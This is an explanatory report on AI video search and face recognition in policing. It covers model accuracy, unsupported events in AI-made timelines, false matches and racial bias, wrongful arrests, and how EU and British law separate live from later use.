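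In the experiments, retrieval helped with questions about finding a particular person from a photograph. Accuracy on these questions rose from 49.5% with the whole video to 60.5% with ForeSea. Cropping the clips tightly around the person made the system less accurate overall, because it removed the surroundings. The longest video lasted about 35 minutes, and half were under four and a half minutes, so twelve hours of station footage would be a much harder test.

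Other models make different mistakes with simpler questions. In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) took one frame per second from 950 crime videos, asked four models whether each frame showed the relevant crime, and then checked 5,909 of the frames by hand.

| Model | Crime videos with at least one flag | Relevant frames found | Other frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 67% | 25% | 6% |
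| LLaVA | 74% | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 78% | 55% |
| InstructBLIP | 99% | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP misses very little because it flags nearly everything, so an investigator would still have to watch most of the video. Cavasin and colleagues preferred Qwen2.5-VL, which wastes less of the investigator's time but flagged nothing in a third of the crime videos. It flagged something in only 23% of the shooting videos.

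The wording of the question also affected the results. When the question was whether a frame showed "something that could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA answered "uncertain" for 80% of the frames, which the software counted as no, and found only 17% of the relevant ones. An investigator who gets nothing from one phrasing should therefore try another.

All four models are small by current standards, and they processed single frames without the seconds before or after. *ForeSea* also used a small model. Larger models that process both images and sound do better but still make serious mistakes. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 118 minutes of footage in 27 recordings from British police body cameras, and asked each for a list of events with times. Their own system and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, scoring 63.1 and 60.6 out of 100 on a measure that gives precision and recall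 equal weight.

Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the events the systems reported had no support in the recording. All four systems did worse on long recordings than on short ones. The researchers' own system scored 68.3 on recordings under two minutes and 53.0 on those over five minutes. It also attributed 27.7% of what people said to the wrong kind of speaker, for example to an officer instead of a member of the public.

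City cameras seldom record sound, so the researchers' version without sound is closer to street surveillance. It scored 56.5, and 13.9% of events were unsupported. However, a body camera moves and films from close up, so neither result would apply exactly to a fixed camera on a pole. News outlets had published most of the recordings, and some may have been in the models' training data.

Questions about causes are harder still. *SurveillanceVQA-589K* (2025), which presents a collection of 589,380 questions and answers about surveillance video, found large weaknesses in eight models, especially on questions about causes or abnormal events. One such question is "Who started the fight?", and a court may care more about the answer to that than about who was there.

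An AI agent runs a search, looks at the clips, decides what to search for next and writes up a timeline. This could save a great deal of work. In a study that Idrees and colleagues describe, researchers needed 20 minutes to transcribe each minute of camera footage. But if the agent picks the wrong person in its first search, every later search will follow that person, and the finished timeline may still look consistent.

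### How much time search saves

The largest reported time savings come from companies and governments. Kinesense's *10 reasons why you should be using video analytics to solve investigations* (2024) describes a British case in which its software cut 643 hours of footage to 70 hours of viewing, saving the police force over £11,000. The company says customers typically save 75% to 95% of their reviewing time. In *Boosting Investigation Efficiency for Cumbria Police*, written for the software company BriefCam, Arroyo (2024) reports that police in a kidnapping case had 1,200 hours of video and identified the suspect in under an hour.

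The British government made a similar claim in June 2026, when it launched a national centre for police AI. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* (2026) states that police in a kidnapping case reviewed 800 hours of footage in three hours, which led to an early guilty plea.

These cases may well be genuine, and in a kidnapping, finding one useful clip without first watching 1,200 hours of footage could save a life. But these are cases that somebody chose to publicise, and none of the three accounts defines "reviewing" or reports whether anyone later watched the footage that the software skipped.

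The time saving reported for search software can depend heavily on which times are compared. For example, an investigator with 100 hours of footage might otherwise watch it at four times normal speed, which takes 25 hours. If staff using the software spend four hours loading the files and two hours checking results, they save 19 hours, or 76%. Comparing only the two hours of checking with the 100 hours of footage would give a saving of 98%. Cavasin and colleagues report a saving of 85% for Qwen2.5-VL, but they compared the model's processing time with the length of the videos, so the figure doesn't include any human work.

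Independent evidence is scarce. Gallo and Thornton, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, timed people on video review tasks and found that synopsis took roughly a tenth as long as fast-forwarding, but they were testing their own tool. The College of Policing evaluation should be more useful because it covers costs and the effect on investigations as well as time. It was due for completion in April 2026, but the college's project description does not yet include results.

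The government plans to pilot software in up to ten police forces during 2026–27 to help officers sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence. It has already announced that all forces will get the software in 2027, so the decision to expand doesn't seem to depend on the pilots' results, though the pilots could still improve how forces use it.

Evidence on related software gives some reason for caution. *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes studies in which AI-drafted reports saved officers no time and could introduce errors even when officers reviewed them. Searching video differs from drafting a report because watching footage takes much longer than typing. But timelines and summaries are more like reports, and checking every line against the video could use up much of the time they save. Mustafa and Husain, whose systems processed a minute of footage in under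 39 seconds, make the same point about their own results but did not measure how long checking would take.

### How a search can mislead

An empty result from Qwen2.5-VL would be very weak evidence that a video contains no shooting, since it flagged nothing in 77% of the videos that contained one. The search may also have skipped a camera, a damaged file or an hour of footage that nobody loaded. Before ruling anything out, an investigator should test the search on something known to be there, such as a clip of an officer carrying a rucksack like the one being sought past the same camera. If the search misses the officer, someone has to watch the footage. The case notes should say "the software found no match on these cameras between these times", not "the person did not pass".

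When software traces a person across several cameras, each camera adds a chance of picking up a lookalike. Hundreds of people may carry a red rucksack through a large station. If each match from one camera to the next is 90% likely to be right, a route with five matches is only 59% likely to be entirely right. Later pictures can seem to confirm earlier ones because they all show the same wrong person. An investigator can guard against this by checking each match separately, looking for a detail such as a torn strap, and leaving a gap in the route where the evidence runs out.

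**Wrong clocks.** Suppose the woman passes the shop with the fast clock at 18:10 and walks 300 metres to the station, which takes about three and a half minutes. The shop's recording shows her at 18:14 and the station's at about 18:13:30, so she seems to reach the station before she passes the shop. Software that uses walking times would reject the correct match and might accept someone else who reached the station four minutes later. Whoever collects the footage should photograph the recorder's clock beside an accurate one. Because clocks drift, it also helps to find an event that two cameras show, such as a particular bus. The file should keep the original times next to the corrected ones.

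**Software can invent details.** Park and colleagues give an example in which VideoLLaMA3 supplied a time for an event that never happened, while ForeSea correctly reported that it could find no such event. These errors add up in a long summary. If 13.6% of events are unsupported and the errors are independent, a timeline of 20 events would contain between two and three unsupported ones on average, and would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that police in Hertfordshire met the same problem in witness statements that software drafted from audio interviews.

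The safeguard is to attach a camera and a time to every statement and delete any that the footage doesn't support. A second model used as a checker helps less than it might seem. Mustafa and Husain's checker agreed with people on 96 of 100 events, but only 25 of the 100 were unsupported, so its true miss rate for unsupported events could be as high as one in five. A link to the footage can also make a false statement look as if someone has already checked it.

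Investigators given a ranked list may be tempted to stop at the first plausible suspect. With the 2013 matching method, the top result was the wrong person about 70% of the time, but the top five included the right person in about two cases out of three. Modern software is more accurate, but the temptation is the same. A police force could require investigators to look through a fixed number of results before choosing one, and to write down why they rejected the others. A colleague who doesn't know which person the team suspects could then compare the pictures again.

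Police seem to accept that the software needs human supervision. In *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals* (2026), a study of a tool for searching video from patrol robots, five of nine participants valued AI features for narrowing an investigation but thought these features could not replace human judgement. One liked being able to click on a point in a timeline or map and go straight to the video. That makes it easier to check the software's results, but the study does not show how often busy investigators would check them.

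### From a search result to evidence

A court normally needs to know that a clip is genuine and what it shows, and how the software found it may not matter much. If a detective finds a woman through a search and everyone can see her on the original recording, a poor search tool doesn't weaken that clip as evidence. The tool matters more when the prosecution relies on its output, for instance to argue that nobody else with a red rucksack entered the station. That argument depends on the software's recall, which is the share of true matches it finds.

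Rules on using video as evidence vary between countries. In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party presenting an exhibit to produce enough evidence to support a finding that the exhibit is what the party claims it is. A witness might explain which recorder the clip came from, who copied it and how inaccurate the recorder's clock was. Under British police guidance on digital evidence, investigators should record every process in enough detail for an independent person to repeat it and get the same result. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code also sets quality standards for the forensic activities it lists, and courts can consider a failure to follow it.

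Investigators should keep the original file untouched and search a copy. A hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file, can show whether the file has changed, because altering even one frame would almost certainly produce a different code. It can't show that the recorder's clock was right or that nobody altered the video before the hash was calculated. *Video Synopsis Algorithms and Framework* (2023) lists saving storage among the benefits of synopsis, but a police force that kept only the shortened video would lose the true order of events and anyone the software had failed to detect.

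Investigators need a log to repeat a search. Cavasin and colleagues' system records the frame, its time, the question, the answer, the model and its confidence. For a criminal case, the log should also show which cameras the search covered, which filters and threshold it used, and which results the investigator rejected. The police have to save the answers as well as the questions, because a vision-language model may answer the same question differently the next day, or the supplier may have replaced the model by the time of the trial.

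Public information about these tools is still limited. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026), researchers found 70 AI tools in use, on trial or in development in the criminal justice system of England and Wales, and concluded that accountability was falling further behind ambition. The government has promised a public register of police AI tools and independent tests of their accuracy and bias. A defence lawyer would need test results for footage like that in the case, because a tool's average accuracy on clear daytime video is a poor guide to its accuracy on video of a dark platform.

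The defence also needs the footage. In England and Wales, investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether they point towards or away from a suspect. If police search for a person with a red rucksack and save only the clips that the search returns, the system may overwrite the rest within days, including footage of someone else with a red rucksack.

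## Face recognition and the legal line between live and later use

Face recognition can sometimes give the police a name, unlike software that finds a person with a red rucksack on twelve cameras. It compares a face on camera with photographs of people the police already know. Police use it both in live monitoring and in investigations after the event, and European law treats the two uses very differently.

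### Two ways of comparing faces

In both uses, a neural network turns each face into an embedding, and the software scores how similar two embeddings are.

Live recognition starts with a watchlist, for example 10,000 photographs of people wanted by the courts. The software compares each face that passes a camera with every photograph on the list. If a similarity score reaches the threshold, officers nearby get an alert and decide whether to stop the person.

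Retrospective search starts with one picture of an unknown person, such as a video frame of a man in a red jacket outside a pharmacy. The software compares it with a large database and lists the most similar faces, starting with the closest. In the British procedure described in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator looks through these candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and considers the other evidence.

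### How many false alerts a crowd produces

The number of false alerts in live use depends on three quantities:

expected false alerts = N × W × q

- N is the number of people who pass the camera.
- W is the number of photographs on the watchlist.
- q is the chance that the software wrongly matches one passer-by with one photograph.

Even a tiny false match rate per comparison, q, matters, because checking 100,000 passers-by against a list of 10,000 people takes a billion comparisons. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, measured the error rates of the software that police in London and South Wales used. About 400 volunteers walked repeatedly through real crowds in London and Cardiff, and the software compared them with some 178,000 police photographs of other people. At a threshold of 0.60, it made ten false matches in 4,000 passes,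 so q was about one in 71 million.

The table scales the results to 100,000 passers-by.

| Threshold | People on the list whom the software found | False alerts, list of 10,000 | False alerts, list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 65 | 7 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 27 | 3 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 14 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 4 | Fewer than 1 |

Relaxing two settings for the London video let the software accept less reliable face detections and more sideways faces. This raised the 85% figure to 89% and the number of false alerts from 14 to 17.

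Precision also depends on how many people on the list walk past. If 20 do, a threshold of 0.60 gives 17 correct alerts and 14 false ones, so 55% are correct. If only two do, precision falls to about 11%. Adding people to the list who have no connection to the area therefore produces more false alerts and hardly any correct ones.

The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. Six volunteers accounted for all ten false matches at 0.60. A commuter who resembles someone on the list could trigger an alert every morning. This problem matters more for permanent cameras than for a van that visits once.

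The software also misses more people in crowds. On the busiest day, it found 91% of volunteers taller than 170 centimetres but only 77% of shorter ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view of them. The researchers asked volunteers not to look down at their phones, so the software would probably find fewer people on an ordinary street.

### Why a candidate list is never empty

A retrospective search with no minimum similarity score returns the nearest faces in the database, however weak the match. Even if the police have never photographed the person in the footage, the software will return a full list of the strangers who look most like them.

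The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software used to search Britain's Police National Database. When the right person was among about 180,000 photographs, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if there is only a 60% chance that the person an investigator is looking for is in the database, the top candidate will be wrong in about 40% of searches, even if the software is perfect.

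A threshold allows the software to return nothing:

| Threshold | Right person returned, when in the database | At least one wrong person returned, when the right one is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

These results overstate how well the software would work in practice, for two reasons. The test pictures were mostly sharp and well lit, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, a quality few street cameras can match. The national database, with more than 19 million custody photographs, is also about a hundred times larger than the one tested. If every batch of 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk of a false match, the 2.7% rate at a threshold of 0.80 would rise to about 94%. The real figure is probably lower, because some faces attract many false matches and others almost none. Even so,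 an investigator can't assume that a high score means the same thing in a much larger database.

### What live recognition has achieved

German federal police tested live recognition on volunteers at Berlin's Südkreuz station in 2017 and 2018. The interior ministry reported that the software recognised more than 80% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of passers-by. The station had about 90,000 passengers a day, so a rate of 0.1% would have meant about 90 false alerts daily.

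London's recent figures are far better. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, more than three million faces passed its cameras in a year and produced 12 false alerts, or fewer than one per 250,000 faces. None of the false alerts led to an arrest. The force typically sets its threshold at 0.64, and Mansfield's test found no false matches at that setting.

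The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. The software wrongly flagged ten people in that period. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, a far better record than any event detector achieved in the French trials.

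Software can recognize a face more easily than it can detect a fight, because it looks for particular people whose photographs it already has. The police also put officers beside the cameras, so an alert can lead to action within seconds.

Besides accuracy, the police case for live face recognition is that no officer can memorise thousands of faces and that some of the people arrested had avoided the police for a long time. IET's *One arrest every 35 minutes during six month facial recognition trial* mentions a woman wanted for more than 20 years for missing a court date over an assault. She was one of 173 people arrested during a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed those cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), so police made roughly one arrest for every 2,700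 people.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. This is weaker evidence than the arrests, because the announcement gives no figure for a similar area without cameras. It also reports that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival used the software to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were presumably correct matches too, but the value of those stops depends on how much crime they deterred, which nobody has measured.

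Accurate software can still achieve very little. Liang's (2026) *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London stations and spent £320,000, but the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from face recognition. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that police in Sussex scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct. Neither result shows how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

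The Washington Post revealed in May 2025 that a private non-profit group, Project NOLA, ran more than 200 cameras with face recognition in New Orleans and sent alerts to police officers' phones. A 2022 city ordinance had limited the police to searching for particular suspects in serious cases. The police chief paused the alerts shortly before the story appeared. The network also helped find one of the men who escaped from the city's jail that month, a real success that its supporters could cite. The main problem was that the city's rules had little effect while another organisation did the scanning. The city also had no official count of false alerts.

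### Who bears the errors

In the National Physical Laboratory's test, false match rates differed greatly by race. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a wrong candidate for 0.04% of pictures of white people, 4.0% of pictures of Asian people and 5.5% of pictures of Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but introduced a different inequality. The software then found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

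A false match puts the person in the police photograph at risk, and that person may know nothing about the case. Who gets falsely matched also depends on whose faces the police search for. With a threshold of 0.70 and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top wrong candidates and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the mix of searches to match police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%.

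Police knew about the system's bias before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that forces successfully pressed to keep using it after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. A longer list of candidates is useful to an investigator, but each extra candidate may be an innocent person whom police must then rule out. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025. The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm, which it says has no statistically significant bias, and forces can start using it in 2027.

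Live recognition has a similar problem at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 33 volunteers, 22 of whom were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference, but there were too few errors to reveal a moderate one.

In London, eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Whether it is significant depends heavily on what share of passers-by were Black. If a third were Black and errors struck at random, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be about 0.3%. Even if half were Black, it would be only 5.5%. The software may not be the whole cause, since a watchlist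 with many young Black men on it gives other young Black men more chances of a false match.

### How a candidate becomes a suspect

The most serious known harm has come from retrospective searches. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search using a poor still from the shop's camera had returned his old driving licence photograph. A detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording. The contractor picked Williams, and police held him for about 30 hours.

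The line-up did not independently confirm the match. The software had searched a huge database for the face most like the thief's, so anyone comparing the line-up with the recording was likely to choose the person the software had found. Detroit settled with Williams in 2024 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based only on a search result or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

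Detroit police made a similar mistake in 2023, when they arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, police more recently jailed a Tennessee grandmother wrongly for nearly six months after a face recognition result, and most known cases have involved people who are not white. Nobody knows the rate of such arrests, because police rarely publish how many searches they run or how many lead to the wrong person.

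An experiment helps explain why human checks fail. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked volunteers to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person. Some volunteers also saw a label giving an earlier judgment of "same" or "different", attributed to a computer or another person. The labels changed how much similarity volunteers required before calling a pair a match, and shifted answers by about one step on the response scale, but didn't make volunteers worse at distinguishing matching pairs from non-matching ones.

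A reviewer can therefore compare both faces carefully and still accept the system's match too readily. The volunteers were not trained examiners, and nobody's liberty was at stake, so the effect on police could be smaller or larger.

Live alerts can mislead officers too. In February 2024, police near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after a false match. They held him for 20 to 30 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, even though he showed them identification. Thompson could at least dispute the match on the spot, whereas someone on a candidate list from a later search may not learn about it until the police arrive.

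### The European line

The EU's AI Act regulates "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The Act classes a system as "real-time" if it captures, compares and identifies without significant delay, and as "post" otherwise. "Real-time" includes "limited short delays", so that police can't avoid the real-time rules by briefly delaying identification.

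| | Real-time use by police in public places | Post use by police |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Banned, with exceptions | Allowed, as a high-risk use |
| Permitted purposes | Finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, finding suspects in listed serious crimes | Must have a link to a crime, a threat of one, criminal proceedings or a particular missing person |
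| Permission | From a court or independent authority before use; in an emergency, police must apply within 24 hours | From a judicial or administrative authority before use or within 48 hours, when searching for a known suspect or convicted person |
| Applies from | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exceptions to the ban apply only in countries that pass a law permitting them. The crimes on the list must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, so police could not use live recognition to look for a shoplifter.

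The Act has a large gap in its rules on later searches. Police need no authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, provided they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. Putting a name to an unknown face from a street camera is a first identification, so police can make the most obvious use of retrospective search without outside approval.

The rules on later use do not apply yet either. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which is now in force (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The postponed parts include the duties on organisations that use high-risk systems (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until these rules apply, later searches fall mainly under data protection law, which already requires police use of biometric data to be strictly necessary.

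### The British position

Britain has no ban on live recognition and no single law about either use. Police rely on general policing powers and on data protection, equality and human rights law. Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports that no law or formal policy sets a threshold, and that one senior official suggested lowering it in an emergency such as a terrorist attack. Mansfield's results show that lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.56 would find more of the people on the watchlist but produce more than four times as many false alerts, which would fall disproportionately on Black people.

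Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, challenged the Metropolitan Police in court and lost. The court found that the force's policy on live face recognition had sufficient safeguards and complied with human rights law, but the judgment did not settle what the rules should be elsewhere. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agreed with the government that the current framework gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

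In November 2026 the government promised a new law under which police could use face recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present. This should also improve precision, because people on the watchlist would be more likely to walk past. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not yet put the bill before Parliament.

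The use of live face recognition is expanding. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports that permanent cameras on Oxford Street, one of London's busiest shopping streets, will start scanning faces in December 2026.

### BriefCam and the French dispute over recorded video

French police can lawfully compare a suspect's picture with photographs in their criminal records database. The dispute over BriefCam concerns a broader kind of search, in which software picks people out of hours of recordings by their faces, clothes or other features.

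The national police bought BriefCam software in 2015 and the gendarmerie in 2017. In November 2023 the investigative outlet Disclose reported that police had used its face recognition function illegally, and the interior minister ordered an inquiry by three government inspectorates. The CNIL concluded in December 2024 that existing rules for criminal investigations allowed investigators to use video analysis software on recordings, but not to use face recognition in this way. It ordered the ministry to comply. In January 2025 a court in Grenoble ruled against the town of Moirans over its use of BriefCam.

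The inspectorates' report also gives an example of why investigators want such tools. La Quadrature du Net's *Note sur l'article 9 de la proposition de loi* quotes it at length. A camera had filmed a violent assault by someone on a scooter, but from too far away to show a usable face. Investigators noticed a two-coloured T-shirt with an unusual design. Over the following days they repeatedly seized the city's recordings, hundreds of hours of them, and used BriefCam to search for similar clothing. Nearly ten days after the assault, the software found someone in an identical T-shirt, which led to an arrest. The inspectorates considered the software indispensable to the result.

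La Quadrature du Net draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if a T-shirt is enough to single out and arrest one person, the software is identifying people biometrically even though it never analyses a face. The association also cites European data protection guidelines under which following people between areas by their physical characteristics counts as biometric identification. The case supports both sides, because the search had a clear target and followed a serious crime, but it also processed images of everyone who appeared on those cameras in the days afterwards.

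### Three cases that test the line

Suppose an operator notices an assault ten minutes late, when police are already looking for the suspect. If software takes his face from the recording and looks for it among everyone now passing the station cameras, that is live recognition. If it compares his face with custody photographs to find his name, the classification is less clear. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a delay is significant at least once the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. By that test, the custody search would probably count as later ("post") recognition, even though it could lead to an arrest two streets away within minutes.

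That outcome is defensible, because the software examines only the suspect's face and not those of the crowd. But the legal label doesn't prevent haste, since officers in a pursuit have as little time to check a candidate as they would after a live alert.

British practice has a third category between live and later use, in which an officer photographs someone in the street and searches for the face at once. The software checks only a person the officer has already chosen. The *Police Use of Facial Recognition Guide* (2025) gives the example of a drunk man who couldn't speak, whom officers identified and took home.

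Suppose a city records 100,000 faces every evening and compares them all with a watchlist of 10,000 at four the next morning. At a threshold of 0.60, it can expect 14 false matches, the same number as if it had compared them live. The delay is long enough for the system to count legally as "post" rather than live, although it scans just as many people. It also produces a record of where people on the watchlist went, but too late for officers to stop anyone at the scene.

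The AI Act will forbid untargeted later use of face recognition with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. A city could argue that it complies because everyone on its list has such a link, even though the people it scans do not. If only the list had to meet this test, the city could scan its whole area every night. The T-shirt search came close to this, although it was for one person.

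Following someone by their red jacket on live video happens in real time, but it may not involve biometric identification. The Act defines biometric data by a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and a jacket is none of these. A filter that looks only for red jackets therefore probably falls outside the ban. Re-identification software is harder to classify because its embeddings can also capture build, hair and the way someone walks, and its developers may not know how much each contributes.

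La Quadrature du Net is right that following someone by their clothing can affect them in much the same way as following them by their face. But a jacket doesn't reveal a name, other people wear similar ones, and its owner can take it off. Treating every clothing search as face recognition would ignore these differences, while leaving clothing searches unregulated would let police follow someone across a city without the permission they would need to search by face. The British government's consultation asked whether its new law should cover such tools, including software that recognises clothing and vehicles, according to techUK's *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework*.

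### Whether later use is less intrusive

The argument for lighter rules on later use is that it affects fewer people, follows a known crime, leaves time to correct mistakes and doesn't interrupt anyone's day. Each of these is true of some searches.

A single search after the event scans fewer passers-by than live recognition does. London's live cameras scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025, according to SE Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, while an investigator with one picture scans one. But the search compares that picture with more than 19 million custody photographs, including some of people who were never convicted. When investigators process images in bulk, later use also loses the advantage of scanning fewer people.

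When police investigate a known crime, the search has a purpose and a limit, provided that the picture shows the person who committed it. The limit is weaker after a riot or a large protest, where cameras film offenders together with thousands of people who did nothing wrong. Crow's Nest reported in October 2026 that French police were accessing footage from 80,000 cameras to identify rioters. Police can also use recordings for purposes nobody had in mind at the time, such as finding out who attended a demonstration last month. Short retention periods protect people from this better than any rule about delay, because police can't search deleted footage.

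The weakest premise for treating live and later use differently is that later use leaves more time to correct mistakes. London's six mistaken stops from live recognition in the year to September 2025 were brief, while the Tennessee woman misidentified in a later search lost nearly six months. Officers tend to discover live errors quickly because the person is there to show identification. A retrospective error can pass from a candidate list to a line-up to an arrest warrant, and look better supported at each step. The extra time helps only if investigators use it to look for independent evidence, such as whether the suspect was in the city that day.

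Most people never notice a later search, which is partly why it is hard to challenge. London's police put up signs where they use live face recognition, so people can object or take another street, but people get no such notice when an investigator searches last week's recording. Live recognition can interrupt what people are doing, because it can lead an officer to someone within seconds. People may also stay away from a protest if they expect cameras to identify them there.

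The argument therefore justifies lighter rules for a search that uses one suspect's picture, concerns a particular crime and leads to an independent check, but not for every search made after a delay. A law could keep the distinction between live and later use while also limiting how many people a search scans and how long footage is kept, and specifying what evidence police need before an arrest.
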